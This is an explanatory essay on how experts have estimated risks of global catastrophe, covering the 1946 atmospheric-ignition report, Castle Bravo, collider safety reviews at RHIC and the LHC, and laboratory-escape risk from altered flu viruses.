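### Why the air does not burn

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out their analysis in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). Nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires a very high temperature. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), over a million times the energy of a typical chemical reaction between two molecules. The fragments hit nearby nuclei and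 heat them. If enough of those nuclei then fuse, the reaction sustains itself and spreads.

However, hot air also loses energy. At these temperatures it contains free electrons, which give off X-rays whenever they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to the X-rays, so they carry the energy away. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than this. For each nitrogen nucleus, the energy gained per second is

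gain = ½ × *n* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × *Q*.

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume and *Q* is the energy from each reaction. The term ⟨*σv*⟩ is the average product of the nuclei's relative speed, *v*, and their cross section, *σ*, the effective size of the target one nucleus presents to another. The half is there because each reaction uses two nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller defined the safety factor as the energy lost per second divided by the energy gained. As long as it stays above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

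They chose their assumptions with a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". Nobody had measured *σ*, so they assumed that any two nuclei that came close enough to touch would react. They also assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV and that all of this energy stayed where it was released.

Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their admission that this was "disquieting". The safety factor fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion °C. But Wiescher and Langanke say a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, less than a ten-thousandth of that.

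A bomb would also have to heat a lot of air at once, because the fragments would fly out of a small fireball before they had lost their energy. Konopinski and his colleagues considered a ball of air 57 metres in radius. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the energy from more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if every atom split and all the energy went into the air. They expected the air to absorb at most 1% of the energy. The bomb in the 1945 test contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fireball, the X-rays would also take more energy from electrons by colliding with them on the way out, which would cool the air faster.

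The report's summary calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but on the last page the three physicists left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They also wanted further work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

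### Later measurements and recalculations

Part of that support came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where a new particle accelerator began operating in 1952. Alexander Zucker and his colleagues used it to measure nitrogen fusion, though for security reasons nobody told them directly why the government wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than assumed in LA-602. The assumption was therefore cautious, but the evidence for this came seven years after the first test.

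Compton and Oppenheimer had also worried about igniting the oceans, and the question came up again when the United States planned underwater tests in 1946. Water is about a thousand times as dense as air and full of hydrogen, but Wiescher explains that it does not ignite, because hydrogen and oxygen nuclei rarely fuse and release little energy when they do.

In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived both fears in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, reported to the Department of Energy that extremely cautious calculations ruled out a fusion chain reaction in air or sea, even with unrealistically large bombs. In a fuller analysis, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979), the Livermore scientists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood concluded that neither the atmosphere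 nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. They calculated that even if the oceans held twenty times as much deuterium, igniting them would take an explosion of 20 million megatons, equal to 400,000 of the largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton Tsar Bomba.

### Compton's "three in a million"

Dudley also repeated a claim that Compton let the project continue because the chance of destroying the world was slightly less than three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In the passage that Inside Science quotes, Compton says he would have stopped if calculations had shown a chance of more than "approximately three in one million", and Buck adds that the result was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

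There is little reason to think anyone calculated such a probability. LA-602 contains only a ratio of energy lost to energy gained. To turn that into a probability, the physicists would have had to estimate how likely each of their assumptions was to be wrong, and by how much. An answer just below the limit would also be quite a coincidence. Bethe replied to Dudley that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

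Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word. Salisbury CND (2025), a British campaign group against nuclear weapons, reproduces a passage on Compton's decision from Ord's *The Precipice*. The passage states that the bombs must never be made without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea, but gives no number.

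Compton may still have told Buck that three in a million was the highest risk he would have tolerated. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance of killing everyone amounts to some 6,900 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), not counting future generations. It is also about equal to the most extinction risk that natural causes could pose over two and a half years, according to the tightest upper limit estimated from how long humanity has survived.

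More recent figures can look precise without being much more informative. *Atmospheric Ignition* (Fotedar, Owusu-Boamah and McCrea, 2024), published in an undergraduate physics journal, puts the probability of a chain reaction at 1.27 × 10^−19. That figure holds only if the paper's model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is surely far larger than that.

### Whether an impossible disaster can be a risk

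Bostrom judges risk by subjective probability, so he still counts the test as an existential risk, the first that people created. One could object that this standard turns any passing fear into an existential risk and lets anyone hold up an experiment by imagining a disaster. If ignition was impossible, as Bethe insisted, perhaps the test posed no such risk and the worry was just mistaken.

But a subjective probability depends on the evidence, not on how frightened anyone is. Teller could name a real reaction that releases energy, and nobody had yet compared the energy it would release with the energy that would be lost. That justified a calculation, whereas a fear with no mechanism behind it would have deserved far less attention. Bethe's check then made the danger seem much less likely, and the Oak Ridge measurements reduced the remaining doubt.

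Teller reasoned similarly in a letter to Fermi in October 1945, writing that the risk had been greater at the first test because their conclusions had then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He had a motive for saying so, since he was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would not ignite the air.

It is harder to say whose knowledge should be used to judge the risk. Bethe had done the calculation and felt certain. Compton had not seen it and, by Bethe's account, went on worrying after the war. A sensible standard is the best evidence the decision-makers could reasonably have obtained, which here would have taken only some physicists' time. By that standard, the danger deserved serious attention in 1942 and was small by 1945. How small depends on whether the physicists had overlooked something. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, raised this worry with Bethe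 before the 1946 underwater tests. He wrote that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what might happen in such unfamiliar conditions.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in the fuel. The fuel was a compound of deuterium and lithium, and the lithium was about 40% lithium-6 and 60% lithium-7. The designers knew that lithium-6 produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and that tritium fuses readily with deuterium, but they treated lithium-7 as almost inert. The fastest neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, which made more tritium and left neutrons free to cause further reactions. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat,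 and one of the boat's crew died later that year.

In both cases the physicists had to identify every reaction that could make a large difference. According to Wiescher and Langanke, LA-602 also left one out. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction could not have ignited the air, but by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the relative concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

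The ignition calculation had a much larger margin for error than the Bravo forecast. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the actual yield, so they could err in either direction, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately chose assumptions that made ignition look more likely. At the temperatures a bomb could reach, an overlooked reaction would have had to multiply the expected energy by far more than the factor of two and a half seen at Bravo to ignite the atmosphere. Some mistakes also made the weapons look more dangerous than they were. In 1942 the Berkeley group thought that a fission bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, which Bethe recalled later proved very difficult.

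Even so, Bravo is strong evidence that an expert team with every reason to be accurate can miss an important reaction. The risk in 1945 therefore depended mainly on the chance that the physicists had made a similar mistake, large enough to reverse their answer. That chance is much harder to estimate than the energy balance of a fireball.

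## Particle colliders and the limits of a safety calculation

Before two new particle colliders started running, people asked whether their collisions could destroy the Earth. In 1999 the concern was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State had built to collide gold nuclei. In 2008 it was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which mostly collides protons at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

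Physicists reviewed the danger each time and found no reason for concern. Similar collisions have happened in nature for billions of years, so they had evidence that nobody had when calculating whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air. But, as with that calculation, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the estimated risk.

### What would have to go wrong

The alarm over RHIC grew out of a 1999 magazine reply in which the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm fears that the collider would make a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he added, apparently as an afterthought, that it might produce strangelets, lumps of a new kind of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a surge of media inquiries. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008)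 recounts that *The Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth" and the laboratory's director appointed a committee. Wilczek was one of its four members. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined strangelets, black holes and a collapse of the vacuum.

The nuclei of ordinary atoms contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, in roughly equal numbers, and a strangelet is a small lump of it. Nobody has ever found one. Jaffe and colleagues list four conditions that would all have to hold for a strangelet to be dangerous. First, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without the intense pressure inside a neutron star. Second, very small lumps would have to last long enough to do harm, since a collision could make only small ones. Third, the collision would have to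 produce such a lump. Fourth, the stable form would have to carry a negative electric charge. Nuclei are positive, so a negative strangelet would attract and absorb them, and might keep growing until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter.

The committee thought each condition unlikely. A strangelet's charge, for example, should be positive. Up quarks have a charge of +2/3, while down and strange quarks have −1/3 each, so equal numbers of all three would cancel out. But strange quarks are heavier, which tends to make them scarcer, and the shortage leaves a positive charge. Later measurements at RHIC also made it less plausible that a collision could produce a strangelet. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) report in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that particles come out of RHIC collisions as if from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A few tens of billions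 of degrees would be enough to break a strangelet apart, so they compare making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace.

A collider could make a black hole only if gravity were far stronger at short distances than Einstein's theory predicts. Some theories allow this by proposing extra dimensions of space, too small for anyone to have noticed. Even then, the black hole should vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes lose mass by giving off radiation, and Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, expect one from the LHC to last roughly 10^−27 seconds. To destroy the Earth, it would have to survive far longer than Hawking's theory predicts, move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it, and swallow matter quickly. Nearly all physicists accept Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed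 it directly when the LHC was about to start, so the reviewers also considered what would happen without it.

The remaining fear is that a collision could change the state of empty space. Physicists think of the vacuum as something that can exist in different states, a little like water and ice. A collider could do this only if our vacuum is not in the lowest-energy state and a collision is violent enough to tip a small region into a lower one. The change would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, far beyond the Earth.

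### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some have far more energy than any accelerator can give a particle. If high-energy collisions could destroy planets or stars, cosmic rays should have done so long ago. Ellis and colleagues calculated how often such collisions happen. The LHC was designed to collide protons head-on with a total energy of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV). When a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, so it needs about 100,000 TeV to match the LHC.

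Cosmic rays with at least that much energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth about 5 × 10^−14 times a second, or less than once every 600,000 years. But the Earth has a surface area of 5 × 10^18 square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old, so it has been hit more than 3 × 10^22 times. Physicists expected about 10^17 collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over its working life. The Earth has therefore been through the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes, and the Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, about a billion.

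This argument works best against vacuum decay, because the destruction would spread regardless of how fast the colliding particles were moving. Jaffe and colleagues cite a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees that about 10^47 comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC's physicists planned about 2 × 10^11 collisions. If none of the natural collisions triggered vacuum decay, the chance that RHIC would do so is at most about 2 × 10^−36.

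The comparison with cosmic rays is weaker for strangelets and black holes. A cosmic ray strikes a particle that is nearly at rest, so whatever it creates flies onward at close to the speed of light. A fast strangelet might break up against ordinary matter before it could slow down, and a black hole without an electric charge might pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their motions largely cancel, so some of the products could move at less than 11 kilometres a second, too slow to escape the Earth's gravity.

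### Looking for missing stars

For black holes, Giddings and Mangano dealt with this weakness by looking at bodies dense enough to stop even the fast ones. They assumed, although they didn't expect it, that the black holes never evaporate. Most would form from charged quarks and so start with an electric charge, which would slow them as they passed through matter. The Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both still exist, so charged black holes can't be dangerous.

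Neutral black holes would escape from the Earth and the Sun, but not from a white dwarf, a burnt-out star with roughly the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth. Giddings and Mangano calculated that cosmic rays would leave more than 5,000 black holes in a suitable white dwarf over ten million years. That figure assumes that all the cosmic rays are iron nuclei, which make fewer black holes because their energy is shared among 56 protons and neutrons. Strong magnetic fields would reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano looked for massive white dwarfs with weak fields. They list eight, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years.

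The last step was to show that a black hole able to threaten the Earth would have consumed these stars by now. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance over which the extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), growth inside the Earth would take longer than the Sun will last. If it is greater, the Earth could be in danger much sooner, and in one version the lower limit on that time is only about 300,000 years. But a black hole would consume a white dwarf roughly 19,000 times faster than it would consume the Earth, and the survival of these stars rules out stable black holes for any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. Together the two ranges cover every distance, so the LHC would not be dangerous at any of them.

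Like the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition, Giddings and Mangano chose pessimistic assumptions wherever they were unsure. They assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest plausible rate in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. They also looked at neutron stars, which are denser still and can stop some black holes that white dwarfs cannot. Neutron stars have very strong magnetic fields, so Giddings and Mangano considered black holes made when cosmic rays hit a companion star, or when neutrinos, which have no charge, hit the neutron star itself.

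The result depends on the collider's energy. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, re-examined the problem for a proposed 100 TeV collider, with about seven times the LHC's design energy, and ruled out stable charged black holes there too.

### How small a risk is small enough

The RHIC committee based its argument about strangelets on the Moon, which has iron on its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron nuclei there about 10^28 times, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. In a separate 1999 analysis, the physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used collisions between cosmic rays in space. Some of these collisions leave slow-moving products, and stars would eventually sweep up any strangelets among them. A star that turned into strange matter would look like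 a supernova, and astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) collected the resulting limits and multiplied them by a world population of 6 billion.

| Analysis | Highest risk of destroying the Earth in ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10^−11 | 0.12 |
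| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 10^−5 | 60,000 |
| Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, rapid destruction | 2 × 10^−8 | 120 |
| Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, destruction over a billion years | 2 × 10^−6 | 12,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero. But Kent objected that the physicists had presented the limits as reassuring in themselves. The committee wrote in the first version of its report that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and his colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million times longer than planned. Multiplying their limit for the planned run, 2 × 10^−8, by 50 million gives 1, so their limit doesn't rule out that the Earth's destruction would be more likely than not over that period.

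Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He also compared the limits with British rules on radioactive waste, which reject a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone alive gives a highest acceptable risk of about 10^−15 a year, and counting future generations lowers it to about 10^−22. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply such a small probability by the world's population. But comparing a tiny chance of killing everyone with a larger chance of killing a few requires some calculation of this kind.

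Some people at the laboratories suggested comparing the risk with the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an existing danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He accepted that an experiment's benefits might justify some risk, but said that its supporters should then make that case openly instead of calling the risk negligible.

Jaffe and colleagues withdrew their reassuring remarks about the limits and said they relied on the theoretical reasons for thinking a dangerous strangelet impossible. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, accepted that his criticism did not affect those reasons. For instance, the evidence from stars would be uninformative if strangelets decayed before reaching one but lasted long enough to do harm on Earth. That possibility does not make strangelets any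 more likely to exist. Kent's stronger complaint was that officials had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original wording and that, as far as he knew, nobody had asked them to reconsider.

### The bias from our own survival

The Earth's survival is subject to the same observation selection effect as humanity's. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that people would find the planet intact even if collisions typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years and the Earth had been very lucky. Evidence from things whose destruction would not have harmed us, such as distant stars, avoids this problem, which is why the white dwarfs that Giddings and Mangano later studied are good evidence.

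Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because the destruction would arrive at the same moment as the first light from it. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. If catastrophes were frequent, most civilisations would live on planets that formed earlier, before the vacuum decayed in their part of space. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years at any given place. Using the RHIC committee's estimate that natural collisions would cause such catastrophes at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator, they put the risk from accelerators below 10^−12 a year.

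Kent disputed this in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If a catastrophe can only strike a planet that already exists, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the Earth's date of formation is no evidence about the risk. This is a good objection for strangelets and black holes, but a weaker one for vacuum decay, which would also destroy the material that future planets would form from. In an extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the argument mainly for vacuum decay. Kent also noted that the factor of 1,000 falls to 10 on the committee's most cautious assumptions, which alone would raise the limit to 10^−10 a year.

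### When the safety argument may be wrong

At a conference in Oxford, Mangano spoke of the chance of a black hole disaster at the LHC as less than 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Like the tiny figure for atmospheric ignition, that holds only if the physics behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

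*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given that", so *P*(*X*|*A*) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report can supply only this number. Suppose that it is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

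*P*(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Replacing one in a billion with 10^−40 would hardly change the total. The correction rarely matters for an ordinary risk, because an extra one in a million makes no practical difference to a 10% risk or to the chance of a house fire.

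To estimate how often scientific arguments fail, Ord and colleagues started with retracted papers. In a large database of biomedical research, about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is a rough guide to how often physics papers are wrong. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and over a third of retractions are for misconduct, but many papers with serious errors are never retracted.

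Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail: the theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet, which was a failure of theory. Castle Bravo's designers overlooked a reaction, which was a failure of the model. As an example of calculation errors, hospital staff give the wrong drug dose about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. The strangelet analysis by Dar and his colleagues needed about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, which is over a million times the yearly risk it was meant to establish.

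The chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, *P*(*X*|not *A*), is a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it should be, and the answer depends heavily on it. The totals below keep the example's other two numbers and assume a population of 6.5 billion.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong | Total chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
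| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million | 13 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

A flaw in a safety argument removes one reason for thinking there is no danger, but it does not create a danger. For the LHC, the other reasons would still include the lack of any evidence for extra dimensions or strange matter, so a figure well below one in a thousand seems defensible. But that figure still has to be defended, and a safety report that gives only the first term doesn't do so. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses AI and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, responds to a similar complaint about guesswork. It argues that decisions about risk often depend on rough expert judgements, and that refusing to make one doesn't help because doing nothing is also a choice.

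Ord and colleagues also address the worry that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that without any mechanism linking the pencil to a catastrophe, not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also applied the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk in the example still rises to about one in 10 million.

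A second argument can make the last term much smaller. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano combine arguments in this way. Small black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their charge, so the Earth and Sun would have stopped them. If they are stable and neutral, the white dwarfs and neutron stars rule out the dangerous ones.

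However, these arguments are not fully independent. A black hole would lose its charge through much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so both arguments could be wrong for the same reason. If the second argument would fail in one out of ten cases where the first does, it lowers the chance of error only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The evidence from stars adds more because it depends on astronomy and on how black holes attract matter at a distance, and does not assume that Hawking was right.

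Ord and colleagues still thought that CERN's safety report should not settle the matter, and they asked for further work by a group with expertise beyond physics. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability that the safety argument is wrong and a catastrophe occurs would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of catastrophe if it were wrong would have to be under 0.15%. Their threshold is generous, since few people would knowingly let an experiment kill 1,000 people, but 0.15% is also a high probability for a disaster that requires several unlikely things to be true.

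### Who should judge

In both cases the laboratory chose the people who checked its safety. Brookhaven's director appointed the RHIC committee, and CERN's management commissioned the 2008 review from five physicists, four of whom worked at CERN. One of them, Mangano, helped to assess a case that relied heavily on his own paper. Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". This does not make the physics wrong, and anyone with the training can check the published calculations. But most people with that training work in particle physics and want to see the results of the experiment. They also have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept, as the "comfortable margin" of 1 in 10,000 showed.

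Kent proposed that society should agree on how much risk is acceptable before anyone plans a particular experiment, and that people with no stake in the experiment should help review it. Ord and colleagues suggested that one team assess the risk objectively while a second argues that the danger is real, and that the teams criticise each other's work over several rounds. Outsiders may need years to learn enough to contribute, but the second team could consist of physicists from other fields.

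Three courts rejected attempts to stop the LHC, but none decided whether it was safe. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to block its start-up. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. In 2010 an appeals court agreed that the case could not proceed, because Wagner had shown only a speculative fear of harm and an order against the American government would not have stopped CERN. The European Court of Human Rights had also refused an emergency request to halt the collider.

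Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge, proposed in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* that a government board should review dangerous research, using cost-benefit analysis to inform its decisions. He valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion. At an assumed risk of one in 10 million a year, RHIC would have an expected cost of $60 million a year, to be weighed against the value of its discoveries. That figure depends heavily on the assumed risk. It falls to about $1.2 million a year at the limit Dar and his colleagues gave for rapid destruction, and rises to $600 million at the RHIC committee's most cautious limit. Under Posner's method, physicists would still have to defend a probability, and the board would have to state publicly how much it valued the future of humanity.

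## Altered viruses and laboratory escapes

Biologists have a record of real laboratory accidents, whereas no collider has ever made a dangerous strangelet or black hole. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites more than 50 documented accidents between 1975 and 2016 that exposed people to especially dangerous microbes. In 1978, less than a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus killed a photographer who worked above a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. The SARS virus caused outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, after the main epidemic had ended.

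These accidents killed few people, but one infected worker could in principle start a pandemic. Unlike leaked poison gas, which thins out, a contagious microbe multiplies as it spreads. If researchers had altered the microbe, people might have little immunity to it.

### Mousepox, anthrax and bird flu

In 2001 a team in Canberra, Australia, published an experiment with mousepox, a virus that infects mice but not people. The researchers hoped to control plagues of mice by altering the virus to make the animals infertile. Instead it killed them, including mice that would normally have survived the disease. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) describes the altered virus as 100% fatal and able to defeat a vaccine. It never escaped, but mousepox is related to smallpox, and biologists began to ask whether they should publish such results. The risk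 was also unseen, because the team was not trying to make a deadlier virus and a review of its aims would have found nothing alarming.

The second episode was the accidental release of a weapon. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Some Western scientists found the story plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

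Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak ended by itself. If the germ had been contagious, thirteen years of false information could have led to far more deaths. The outbreak also shows that the record of accidents is incomplete, particularly for secret programmes.

The third episode began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported altered bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets because the animals catch influenza much as people do. The original virus, H5N1, rarely infects people, but it has killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier called his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". An American advisory board at first opposed publishing the studies in full, then recommended publishing revised versions, which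 appeared in 2012.

Influenza researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complained that the researchers then decided to resume without giving governments, funders or international organisations a say. In October 2014 the American government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. People often call these gain-of-function experiments, although the term also covers much harmless research.

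The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department published a framework for reviewing such proposals. According to *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, reports emerged in January 2019 that the department had approved new experiments without telling the public.

Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014) defended the ferret studies in *Reply to “Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?”*. They argued that the studies proved bird flu could become transmissible between mammals, which gave people a reason to prepare better treatments, vaccines and surveillance. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, replied that governments should have been preparing anyway, and that some already were. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create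 Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they also argued that the experiments should be compared with other influenza research that the same money could buy, most of which carries little or no risk of a pandemic. Casadevall and colleagues thought that public concern might bring in enough money for both. Even then, the experiments' benefits would have to be large enough to justify their risk.

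### Estimating the risk of a pandemic

Lipsitch and Inglesby tried to put a number on that risk. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Between 2004 and 2010, American level 3 laboratories reported four infections among staff working with "select agents", the microbes and toxins that the government regulates most closely. All the laboratories registered for such work, at levels 2 to 4, had operated for a combined 2,044 laboratory-years. The number at level 3 alone was not public, so Lipsitch and Inglesby divided by the total:

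4 ÷ 2,044 ≈ 0.2% a year.

The true rate at level 3 should be higher, since the total includes other laboratories.

Next they needed the chance that one infection would spread out of control. A computer simulation had put it at 10–20%, and simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. Using the wider range, the chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year is between

0.2% × 5% = 0.01% and 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%.

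That is between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 800. Data from one American institute gave a higher rate, three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

To estimate the deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of a world population of 7 billion, as past influenza pandemics had. The virus might kill 60% of the people it infected, like H5N1, or only 1% if it were much weaker. Multiplying these figures gives between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths, but the paper gives 2 million and 1.4 billion. The 2 million looks like a misprint for 20 million, the figure needed to reach the paper's final result of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

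These risks add up across laboratories. In 2017, fourteen laboratories were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals. If each had a 0.01–0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year, the chance that at least one of them would do so within ten years would be 1.4–13%.

### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that these averages ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the chance of a viral infection below 1 in 70,000 for each worker per year. He assumed that sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs made his staff at least ten times safer. Vaccination would prevent 65% of the remaining infections, and prompt treatment with antiviral drugs 80% of those that were left. That gives

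1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 10 million.

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so Fouchier expected less than one infection in a million years.

Fouchier also concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years. He reasoned that a worker who had received the vaccine and drugs would release perhaps a hundredth as much virus. Quarantine would cut the number of people exposed from about 100 to one at most, and a virus adapted to ferrets should be at most half as contagious in humans.

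| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | at least 0.2% | below 0.0001% |
| Chance that it spreads | 5–60% | below 0.00025–0.003% |
| Both together | 0.01–0.1% | below 0.000000003% |
| Share of the world's population infected | 24–38% | lower, no figure given |
| Share of infected people who die | 1–60% | well below 60%, no figure given |

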